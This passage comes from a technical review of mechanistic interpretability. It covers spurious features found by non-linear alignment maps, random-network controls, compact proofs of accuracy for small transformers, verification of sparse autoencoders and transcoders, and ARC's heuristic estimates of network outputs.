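For example, with D = 2, t = 1, m = 3, g = 1 and s = 0.5, any c between 1 and 2 works. The condition does not require the two directions to be related, and they can even be perpendicular. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter assumptions.

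To show that this happens in real models, the researchers invented a rule that no English speaker follows. Masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the man next to the counter is" and "the woman next to the counter are". The researchers used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation and then applies a linear map to two of the coordinates. In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, swaps through this map gave the subject's gender strong control over whether the verb was singular or plural.

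Nobody would propose that rule as an explanation, but researchers had taken the other example seriously. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for this, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that appeared to work.

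Sutter and colleagues then moved activations around the two-dimensional space that the map had found. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular one. For subject-verb agreement in number, where they expected a genuine feature, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs. Removing the two-dimensional space for the carry lowered Llama's addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at about 99.1 per cent. The researchers could also use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry never does.

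This is good evidence that the carry variable was spurious, but not proof. Models can compensate for missing components, so a small drop in accuracy does not prove that the space was unused, and Llama may still represent the carry non-linearly. The definition also depends on the two directions being "causally independent", for which Sutter and colleagues give sufficient conditions but no general definition. English speakers can easily decide that gender and verb number are unrelated because they know the grammar, but this decision would be much harder for a mechanism that nobody understands yet.

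### Limiting the map and testing new inputs

One response to the triviality theorem is to limit how complex an alignment map may be. Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or penalising it for its description length, but never settled on a rule. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends linear maps where there is reason to think the variables are represented linearly. During the training of the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance, while a powerful map scored almost perfectly from the start. The paper treats this as an intuitive reason to favour the linear map, but one it cannot turn into a formal argument. The linear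 map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may have learned part of the task.

Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard against lookup tables. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could reuse names from training. When the researchers tested with completely different names, even the powerful maps failed on the randomly initialised model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one fairly well. However, the parasite features also worked on held-out inputs. A parasite follows a simple geometric rule, so it works on any new input where both directions still behave the same way, and testing on such inputs will not expose it.

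### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, in which a researcher fits a simple model to a complicated one. The researcher has to specify which questions about the network the explanation should answer and how often each one comes up, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure the error in its answers. The questions can include what would happen under an intervention. Probing, circuit discovery and causal abstraction all fit this description but differ in these choices, so describing them this way makes their assumptions easier to compare.

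One experiment used the language model BERT with random weights, so it could not have learned anything about sentiment. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activations were still significantly correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted sentiment with better than trivial accuracy. A standard correction for running many tests at once removes the weak correlations. The probe's success needs a different control, which is to run the same analysis on random networks and check whether the trained network does clearly better. For probing, this control removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

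This kind of control is unusually easy to run on neural networks. A researcher can randomise all the weights, randomise a single block, or use a checkpoint from partway through training, and each comparison tests a different alternative. A random-network control would have caught the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models, though Méloux and colleagues themselves call removing such artefacts "a low bar". The same control could easily miss a parasite feature, because the direction that controls verb number is learned in training.

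Controls also can't distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues identify two causes of this problem, which need different remedies. The first is underspecification, where the data are too limited to separate the candidates, as when several probes fit the same activations. Restricting the allowed explanations helps in this case. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour, as with the backup heads in GPT-2. Restricting explanations to a simpler class would then hide some of the mechanisms, so the researcher has to ask more specific questions, usually with more targeted interventions.

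They also warn against measuring one thing and claiming another, such as reporting a successful probe as evidence that the network computes a concept. A successful swap shows that a researcher can control the output through a subspace. To claim that the network relies on that subspace, the researcher also needs evidence from ordinary runs, such as an ablation that damages the behaviour. The carry variable in Llama passed the swap test but failed the ablation test, so a paper would be correct to claim only that this subspace can change the tens digit.

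### Accepting a class of explanations

Another option is to define which explanations count as the same instead of looking for a single one. Sun and Toneva call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Because real interpretations may match only approximately, Sun and Toneva also measure the distance between the two sets of implementations. This distance is the furthest that any member of either set lies from the nearest member of the other.

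Listing all the implementations is impossible, so they estimate equivalence by sampling. For each of two models, they create variants by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation intact. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other model, after the best linear translation. If the two models share an interpretation, this is like tossing a coin. If s is the average number of times, out of the two comparisons in each round, that a model's own variant is closer, the score is

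1 − |s − 1|

It is 1 when each model's variant wins half the time, and 0 when the variants always win.

On the hand-written transformers that detect rearrangements of 1 to 10, models with the same interpretation scored high. The four sorting interpretations averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting ones. For indirect-object identification, earlier studies found that GPT-2 models share one circuit and Pythia models share another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If these scores are reliable, a researcher could work out how a Pythia model with 160 million parameters does the task and apply the result to one with 2.8 billion.

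The method doesn't require specifying the shared interpretation, which avoids much of the difficulty of choosing among candidates. But it needs a circuit from which to create variants, so a mistake in the circuit can affect the comparison. The comparison also depends on how detailed the interpretations are. Sun and Toneva prove that the distance between two interpretations is at most the measured difference between the models' activations plus several other terms, including how much each interpretation's implementations vary. A vague interpretation's implementations vary widely, so the bound is not very informative. In the extreme case, where the interpretation specifies no internal steps and every alignment map is allowed, every circuit for the task implements it. The triviality theorem shows that unrestricted maps cause much the same problem for more detailed interpretations.

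Whether a lack of uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares it with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The count explanation and the OR-and-AND explanation can both be used to predict the exclusive-or network's answers, but the count explanation can't be used to predict what happens when h2 alone changes, because it treats the two neurons as one variable.

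## Proofs that an explanation is correct

Researchers can also judge an explanation by what it helps to prove. Suppose a researcher wants to guarantee that a network answers at least 90 per cent of its possible inputs correctly. Running the network on every input gives the exact figure but usually takes far too long. A researcher who understands how the network works may be able to prove the guarantee without most of those runs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures an explanation's quality by how short a proof it yields and how tight a lower bound that proof gives on the network's accuracy.

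The exclusive-or network is a very small example. Both of its hidden neurons depend on a and b only through the sum a + b, so checking the three possible sums covers all four inputs. This saves little here, but a network that used only the sum of twenty input bits would need 21 checks instead of about a million.

### A program and an argument

The statement to prove has the form

E[ f(correct answer, M(x)) ] ≥ b

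where M is the network and the average runs over the input distribution. If f is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the accuracy.

The proof consists of a program C, which takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that C(M′) is at most the accuracy of M′ for every network M′ with the same architecture. Running C on the trained weights gives the bound b. Because the argument covers every network, a mistaken explanation can make the bound worse but can't make it false.

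Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs, since the written argument is short by comparison. They measure tightness by dividing the bound b by the true accuracy. A program that always returns 0 gives a valid proof without any computation, but its bound is uninformative. At the other extreme, the brute-force program runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy.

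Trained weights rarely match an explanation exactly, so the program also has to account for the difference. Suppose the exclusive-or network computed h1 = ReLU(a + 0.9b) instead of ReLU(a + b). The program could check the ideal network, in which the weights are equal, and then bound the difference between the two networks' outputs. That difference is at most 0.1, and the ideal outputs are all 0.5 away from the threshold, so every answer must still be right and the program would return b = 1. With a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.9, the difference could be as large as 0.6. The program could then not guarantee a correct answer on any input and would return b = 0, even though the network still gets three of the four inputs right.

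In an ordinary ablation, circuit scores depend heavily on which replacement values the researcher picks. A proof avoids this choice by allowing for whichever value does the most damage, which Gross and colleagues describe as a "pessimal ablation".

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention head, no perceptron layers and 32-dimensional token vectors. They trained 151 of them from different random seeds, and the average accuracy over all 64⁴ sequences (about 17 million) was 99.92 per cent.

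The networks solve the task by attending to large numbers and copying them. At the last position, the attention head gives each number a score that grows with its size, then converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so in the sequence 38, 39, 40, 41, the 41 gets about 71 per cent of the attention. Attending to a number then raises that number's output score more than any other's. This copying fails for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers has little effect, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the attention head.

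The brute-force proof uses none of this and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. A much shorter proof, called cubic, uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Gross and colleagues show that the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain at most three different numbers. For the sequence 5, 17, 40, 23, the simpler ones keep the maximum (40) and the last number (23) and fill the other places with numbers from the original, as in 5, 5, 40, 23 and 17, 17, 40, 23. The program then has to consider only combinations of three numbers, each in its least favourable order. This takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still proves an accuracy of 95.3 per cent.

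Sub-cubic proofs are shorter still, too short to check every combination of three numbers. They rely on the finding that smaller numbers get less attention. For all numbers at least a certain distance below the maximum, they use the most harmful copying behaviour of any of them. They also bound some contributions separately, which can lose a lot of information. For example, if one contribution is y and another is −y, with y anywhere from 0 to 10, their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. Moving the average of one contribution into the other before taking minimums allows the opposing parts to cancel. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

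The low-rank variants also use the structure of the attention scores, which form a 64 × 64 table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that could receive attention. All the rows follow nearly the same rising pattern, so a single component, about 620 times as strong as the next, describes almost the whole table. The program can calculate this component exactly and bound the remainder. A similar shortcut works for the direct path.

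| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 0.633 | 2¹³ |
| Both low-rank | 2²¹ | 0.610 | 2¹³ |
| Attention table never multiplied out | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |
| The same, with low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 2¹³ |

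The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks, and the other figures are rounded to the nearest power of two. The last column counts the values that a proof must look up case by case because no explanation covers them. For brute force, these are the 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ sequences, for a total of 2³⁰.

The low-rank proofs save no work at this size. They still require multiplying out the matrices responsible for copying, for which the researchers found no shortcut. They do show the drawback of relying on an approximate explanation, since each further simplification of the network leaves more error for which the program must use the worst case.

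Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Those that used more understanding of the network were generally shorter but proved weaker bounds, though this does not show that understanding itself weakens bounds. Among proofs of the same type, bounds were tighter for networks whose attention tables were closer to a single component, which the explanation describes more accurately. This relationship was only moderate (R² = 0.41 for the strategy where it was clearest) and comes from one toy task.

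The savings are much larger for longer sequences. For a network that finds the largest of twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and showed that average accuracy is at least 88.4 per cent. Testing a random sample is a better way to estimate accuracy alone, and puts it at about 99.5 per cent. But a sample can't rule out rare failures with certainty, and its result doesn't reflect how well the network is understood.

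### How small errors compound

The weakest bounds listed come from proofs that never multiply out the attention table, which is the product of four matrices. Each matrix consists of a part that the researchers understand plus a remainder that looks like noise. A proof can save work by bounding the four remainders separately and combining the bounds, but the combined bound can be far larger than the actual error.

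After Gross and colleagues removed the understood parts of one of their networks, the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the remaining matrix was about 1.85. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7 on the same scale, so an error of this size hardly matters. The table below shows the upper bounds that various methods give for this difference.

| How the program bounds the error | Bound |
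|---|---|
| Multiply out the matrices and read off the answer | 1.85 |
| Multiply them out, then use the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four matrices | 2,732 |

The largest singular value of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. The product of the four values therefore covers the worst case, in which each matrix sends the vector it stretches most into the direction the next matrix stretches most. Noise almost never lines up this way, but the program has to allow for it unless someone can explain why it doesn't happen. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is quicker to compute but gives an even looser bound because it combines the stretching in every direction. A bound of 43 corresponds to a difference of about 6 between numbers,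 while a bound of 2,732 corresponds to a difference of about 390. The numbers only go up to 63, so with the larger bound the proof can't even establish that larger numbers get more attention.

A more careful method, which tracks differences within rows, lowers the bound to about 97 without multiplying any of the matrices together, and to under 6 if it multiplies some of them. The short proofs in the table depend on these improvements, which the researchers had to find by hand for this architecture.

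The problem gets worse with depth. If the worst case at each of ten successive steps is three times the typical case, the final bound is about 59,000 times too large. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why errors don't build up across a network's layers. If they are right, even a complete account of everything meaningful in a large model could yield a useless bound, because the proof would also have to account for the noise. One response is to estimate what typically happens instead of bounding the worst case.

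### Perceptron layers as numerical integration

The networks that find a maximum have no perceptron layers, which are harder to summarise because of their nonlinear functions. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a transformer with one such layer. The transformer adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 50 + 20 gives 11.

Earlier researchers had found that the network represents the inputs a and b as positions on circles, and that its perceptron layer doubles an angle. They established the doubling by running the layer on every input, which does not explain how the layer does it. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. Added together, the rectangles approximate the integral

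∫ ReLU[ cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ) ] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos( k(a + b − c) )

where φ runs from −π to π, c is a possible answer, and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Other values of c can come close for a single k, so the network combines several.

The explanation predicts that a neuron with phase φ on the input side has phase 2φ on the output side, and the trained network's weights matched this almost perfectly (R² above 0.99). It also turns the question of how well the layer works into a standard problem of approximating an area with rectangles. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so each rectangle's error can be bounded using only its width and where the neuron's phase falls within it. If 100 neurons had evenly spaced phases, each at the centre of its rectangle, the total error would be at most 2π²/100, or about 0.2, compared with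 an integral of 0.67 at the correct answer.

The phases in trained networks are less regular, but the program can read them from the weights and add up the individual errors. This let Yip and colleagues prove a bound on the layer's output in time proportional to the number of weights, without running the layer on all 59² pairs of inputs. They set a modest standard for a meaningful bound, requiring only that the error be smaller than the average size of the integral. The bound applies to one layer's output, whereas Gross and colleagues bounded the accuracy of a whole network, but it covers a nonlinear layer that previous explanations had treated as a black box.

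### Choosing between rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to settle a disagreement about how small networks combine permutations, such as "swap the first two objects, then reverse all five". One earlier team had concluded that the networks multiply matrices that represent the permutations, and another that they sort the permutations into families called cosets. Both had identified real patterns in the weights, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together.

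According to the new explanation, the score for a possible answer z, given the permutations x and y, depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity permutation exactly when z is the correct answer. All 14,400 input pairs are therefore equivalent, so running an ideal network with this symmetry on one pair establishes how it behaves on all of them.

The program that computes the bound works in four steps:

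1. It uses the explanation to build an ideal network from the trained one.
2. It finds the margin by which the ideal network prefers the correct answer to any other.
3. It bounds how far the trained network's scores can differ from the ideal ones on each pair of inputs.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the difference.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. For 45 of them, the program proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent in 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved nothing for roughly half of the networks, and a program based on the coset explanation proved nothing for any of the 100.

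The researchers found that many of the networks without a useful bound did not fit the explanation. In some, for example, a quantity that should have been the same for all the neurons in a group varied between them. Among the 55 networks without such defects, the average proved accuracy was 91.7 per cent. All 100 networks had the simpler patterns that the earlier teams had reported, so looking for those patterns would not have revealed these defects.

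Causal interventions were less useful here. A series of them had supported the coset explanation, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation could not be true, the results still seemed to support it.

However, a loose bound is not strong evidence against an explanation, because a clumsy translation of the informal explanation into a program can discard true information. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset program may have been stronger than necessary. They therefore consider a loose bound inconclusive, although they treat a tight one as strong support for an explanation.

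A tight bound doesn't make an explanation unique either. The proof for the exclusive-or network used only the fact that both hidden neurons depend on a + b. That fact is compatible with both the count explanation and the explanation built from OR and AND, so the proof gives no reason to prefer one. The guarantee also covers only outputs. The claim that short proofs require an accurate account of the internal steps as well is based on experience with trying to write them. No theorem rules out a short proof based on a mathematical accident that nobody would call an explanation.

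In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) nevertheless consider compact proofs a promising way to grade explanations from any source, because the score rewards both accuracy and simplicity. (Jaburi also worked on the permutation proofs.) They add that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models, where superposition adds more noise.

Researchers have written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper applies the approach to crosscoders, whose latents are shared across layers. A proof can therefore follow the same latents from one layer to the next instead of translating between separate dictionaries.

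### Verifying replacement models

Ladner and Althoff's work on sparse autoencoders and transcoders has a narrower goal. They do not try to prove that a whole model is accurate. They use automatic verifiers, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* does for circuits, to bound the error of a replacement model at one layer. Their error condition for autoencoders has a counterpart for a transcoder TC:

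‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in a set H

A replacement of either type that meets its condition is δ-equivalent to the original on H.

The set H represents rewordings of a sentence. Ladner and Althoff choose a word in the sentence and create variants by changing the words before it. They record the activation at the chosen word for each variant, then take the smallest box that contains all these activations. The box also contains combinations of coordinates that none of the variants produced, and that perhaps no sentence could produce. A guarantee that covers the whole box is therefore stronger than one about the variants alone, but harder to obtain.

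To check the condition, they join the original layer and its replacement into a single difference network, which sends the same activation through both and subtracts the results. For example, suppose the layer computes ReLU(h), the transcoder computes 0.8·ReLU(h), and h lies between −1 and 2. Considered separately, the outputs range from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 1.6, which guarantees only that they differ by at most 2. The difference network gives a tighter bound because it uses the same h for both. On this interval, ReLU(h) lies between 2h/3 and 2h/3 + 2/3. When these bounds are applied to both outputs, most of the h term cancels in the subtraction, and the bound on the difference falls to 0.93.

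The true maximum in this example is 0.4, at h = 2. A search for bad inputs could find that point, which would show that δ must be at least 0.4. Ladner and Althoff report a lower bound from such an adversarial search and an upper bound from the verifier, and the smallest valid δ lies between them. For an autoencoder on the first layer they tested in detail in Llama 3.2 1B, the median lower and upper bounds were 0.06 and 0.23 when the variants replaced a single word with a synonym, and 0.19 and 1.9 when a language model reworded the whole sentence.

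Later layers were less faithful in all the models tested. In GPT-2, the lower bounds rose along with the upper ones, so the trend isn't merely a result of the verifier becoming less precise. GPT-2's transcoders had larger errors than its autoencoders, as one might expect, since their task is harder.

Ordinary training doesn't prepare a replacement model for such a test, because it minimises the error on recorded activations and ignores the activations around them. Ladner and Althoff therefore retrained an autoencoder on layer 6 of GPT-2 with an additional penalty on the size of the set of possible errors over each box. This verification-aware training tightened the verified upper bound by about 90 per cent. The average number of latents active on an original sentence fell from 74 to 14, though the reconstruction of those sentences became slightly worse. The median verified bound was still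 about 50, so the remaining error is not obviously small.

A close reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the same latents stay active. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active latents for the original sentence with the 20 most active at other points in the box. They divided the number of latents on both lists by the number on at least one, so 10 shared latents give an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. The figures below are averages over layers for the worst points their search found.

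| Replacement model | One synonym | Whole sentence reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |

A more thorough search might find lower overlaps, so these figures are only upper bounds on the worst-case overlap. To guarantee a minimum overlap, the verifier calculates the range of values each latent can take over the box. A latent must stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Even after retraining, only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 passed this test on layer 6 of GPT-2, which guarantees an overlap of 0.05 to 0.08.

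Low overlap can come from changes in GPT-2 as well as from flaws in the replacement. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21 per cent of the single-synonym variants, so some of its internal activity may have changed too. High overlap can also be misleading, because a replacement that always activated the same 20 latents would score a perfect 1 while revealing nothing about the model. Overlap is therefore meaningful only when δ is also small.

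All these guarantees apply to one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff build a separate box for each layer from recorded activations, and do not propagate the original set of sentences through the model. If a rewording they did not record produces an activation outside the box at some layer, the certificate for that layer doesn't cover it. Propagating the set would close this gap, but the estimated ranges tend to grow at each layer until they are too wide to be useful. Gross and colleagues had much the same problem when they multiplied bounds on noise.

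Ladner and Althoff propose to verify each block of the model separately and then show that every possible output of one block falls inside the box for the next. The current boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Enlarging them would loosen the bounds on δ, so Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining the language model to keep its activations within narrower ranges.

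## Explanations that predict outputs without sampling

The bounds that Gross and colleagues proved became loose because a proof has to allow for the worst case at every step. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, instead seeks a good estimate without proving a bound. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation is advice that an algorithm takes as input along with a network's weights. The advice is good if it helps the algorithm estimate the network's average output accurately and with little computation.

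This advice need not be human-readable. ARC expects it to be a formal object that may be as large and incomprehensible as the network, because trained networks probably contain structure too complex for anyone to understand in full. Limits on length and running time therefore replace any measure of how simple an explanation is for a human reader. But an explanation that is perfect by this standard could still teach researchers nothing about how the network works.

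ARC illustrates the idea with a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold. If each condition holds for one random input in a million, and the three are independent, the probability of a flag is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this only by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knew the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million.

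### The presumption of independence

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed making estimates by assuming that quantities are independent, then revising the estimates if someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

Mathematicians have long reasoned about prime numbers in this way. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, mentions twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If the primality of n + 2 were independent of the primality of n, both would be prime for about one n in 191. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to one in 95. For 1/3 of all n, neither number is a multiple of 3. Independence would give 4/9, so the estimate falls to one in 127. Making the same correction for every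 larger prime gives about one in 145.

The first correction moved the estimate further from the final value, and later ones brought it back. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. It is always open to revision by a further argument, unlike a proof, which stays valid whatever else people learn.

### The average output of the exclusive-or network

Suppose the inputs a and b of the exclusive-or network are independent fair bits. The true average of its output is then 0.5.

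The crudest heuristic argument replaces every quantity with its mean. The mean of a + b is 1, so h1 = ReLU(1) = 1 and h2 = ReLU(0) = 0, and the estimated output is 1.0. The argument fails because a + b is sometimes 2, which activates h2.

A better argument also keeps track of the variance of a + b, which is 1/2, and treats a + b as if it followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with that mean and variance. For a Gaussian Y with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

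E[ReLU(Y)] = μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. This gives averages of 1.025 for h1 and 0.282 for h2, and an estimated output of 0.461.

| What the algorithm tracks about a + b | Average h1 | Average h2 | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean and variance | 1.025 | 0.282 | 0.461 |
| Mean, variance and fourth cumulant | 1.021 | 0.294 | 0.433 |
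| Exact values | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first is the mean, and the second is the variance, or the covariance for two variables. The third and higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The distribution of a + b is symmetric, so its third cumulant is zero, and its fourth is −1/4. Correcting for the fourth cumulant makes the estimate worse here, because a + b has only three possible values and a slightly adjusted Gaussian describes such a distribution poorly.

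### Cumulant propagation

Larger networks suit the method better. A neuron in a wide layer adds up many small contributions, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is usually close to Gaussian. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply it to multilayer perceptrons with random weights, n neurons in every layer and Gaussian inputs. Their algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and never runs that network on an input. The version that tracks means and covariances works as follows:

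1. At a weight matrix W, it replaces the mean vector μ with Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
2. At a ReLU, it pretends that the incoming values are jointly Gaussian, and computes each neuron's new mean and variance with formulas like the one above.
3. For each pair of different neurons, it multiplies their old covariance by the probability that the first is active and by the probability that the second is. A covariance of 0.1 between two neurons that are each active half the time becomes 0.025.
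4. It repeats these steps for every layer and returns the mean of the output.

More accurate versions track cumulants up to a higher order K, which takes more compute. Wu and colleagues show that the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows.

The algorithm needs two adjustments to achieve this. The covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n, so the terms that step 3 leaves out soon become negligible as the width n grows. But a neuron's covariance with itself (its variance) does not shrink with width, so leaving out terms in which a neuron repeats would cause a permanent error. The algorithm therefore calculates these terms separately. When K is odd, it also keeps a summary of the next order up. When the researchers removed these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

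### A standard for estimates that can be wrong

If estimators are allowed to make errors, there has to be some way to tell a good one from a bad one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues looked for axioms in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024). One candidate was accuracy, which roughly requires an estimator's average error over a distribution of problems to be zero. Under this axiom, an estimate of 0.46 for the exclusive-or network would be acceptable if overestimates on other networks offset it. But the paper demonstrates barriers to building an accurate estimator for two problems, and ARC did not adopt accuracy as its definition.

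ARC now compares estimators with random sampling. Its matching sampling principle says that an algorithm with the right advice can always do at least as well as sampling. The first formulation in *Competing with sampling* had a loophole, because the advice could include the network's average output. To close it, ARC splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must find the average over x for a random c, which is drawn only after the advice is fixed. With 100 bits of context, there are about 10³⁰ different averages, too many to include in the advice.

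For an architecture M with weights θ, the principle is as follows. For every M there is an estimator G, such that for every θ there is advice π, no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

- G runs in time O( Time(M_θ) / ε² ), where Time(M_θ) is the time for one run of the network.
- Averaged over random contexts, the squared error satisfies E_c[ ( G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)] )² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x M_θ(c, x) ].
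- G is mechanistic.

Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs achieves the running time and average squared error in the first two conditions. Sampling would therefore satisfy the principle trivially without the third condition, which relies on the term "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of that term, although the rest of the principle is precise.

ARC informally describes a mechanistic estimator as one that deduces the average from the network's structure, whereas sampling generalises from examples. Suppose a simple heuristic argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator tests, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator must return 100/2ⁿ, because nothing it has deduced implies that the other inputs also give 1. If the network does output 1 everywhere,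 ARC expects that fact to have a short explanation, but the estimator can't assume that one exists.

Even this rule leaves doubtful cases. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* allows an estimator to examine randomly chosen parts of a system, provided that it doesn't assume the other parts are similar. When Wu and colleagues tested their algorithm with a smoother alternative to ReLU, they computed the necessary integrals by evaluating functions at 100 fixed points, which they concede is arguably not mechanistic.

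### Why advice might be enough

The principle depends on the belief that surprising behaviour always has a reason. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) credits the mathematician Timothy Gowers with the name "no-coincidence principle". For example, a reversible circuit on three bits rearranges the eight possible inputs. If a long, complicated circuit behaved like a random rearrangement, the chance that it returned every input unchanged would be 1 in 8!, or 1 in 40,320. With ten bits, the chance would be 1 in 1,024!, so anyone who found a circuit that did this would look for an explanation, such as its second half undoing its first half.

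ARC applies the same reasoning to a network with 100 input bits that outputs 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimated average of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. Sampling can detect this difference with about 10,000 runs. The gap is too large to be chance if the 2¹⁰⁰ outputs are independent, so some structure must explain it. Perhaps different parts of the network reuse the same inputs, and the advice can identify the resulting correlations. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter and, by chance, 49 per cent of their 1,024 settings give a 1. The advice then only needs to specify which bits matter, and the estimator can try all 1,024 settings. If it had time for only 512, it could check those, count the rest as 0.5, and still do slightly better than sampling.

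This makes the principle plausible but does not prove it. ARC also hopes that an estimator that can match sampling on every network would greatly outperform sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

An estimate can be badly wrong if the advice behind it is mistaken, unlike the bound from a compact proof. ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify the advice. Someone could have searched through many sets of weights to find one whose average is unusual purely by luck. The advice can include this fact, but no short argument from the weights alone would confirm it.

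### Results on random networks

For wide perceptrons with random weights, Wu and colleagues proved a result stronger than the principle requires. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total. Their best algorithm takes on the order of n/ε², a factor of n fewer, because it stores the cumulants of order three and above in a compressed form that every step preserves. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and a tolerance ε² of at most about 1/n².

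They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks, which the proof does not cover, and used the average over about 17 billion samples as the true answer. With 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the algorithm beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes reached the same error with less than 1/100 of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. Spreading the sampled inputs more evenly, a technique called quasi-Monte Carlo, improved sampling by at most a factor of ten.

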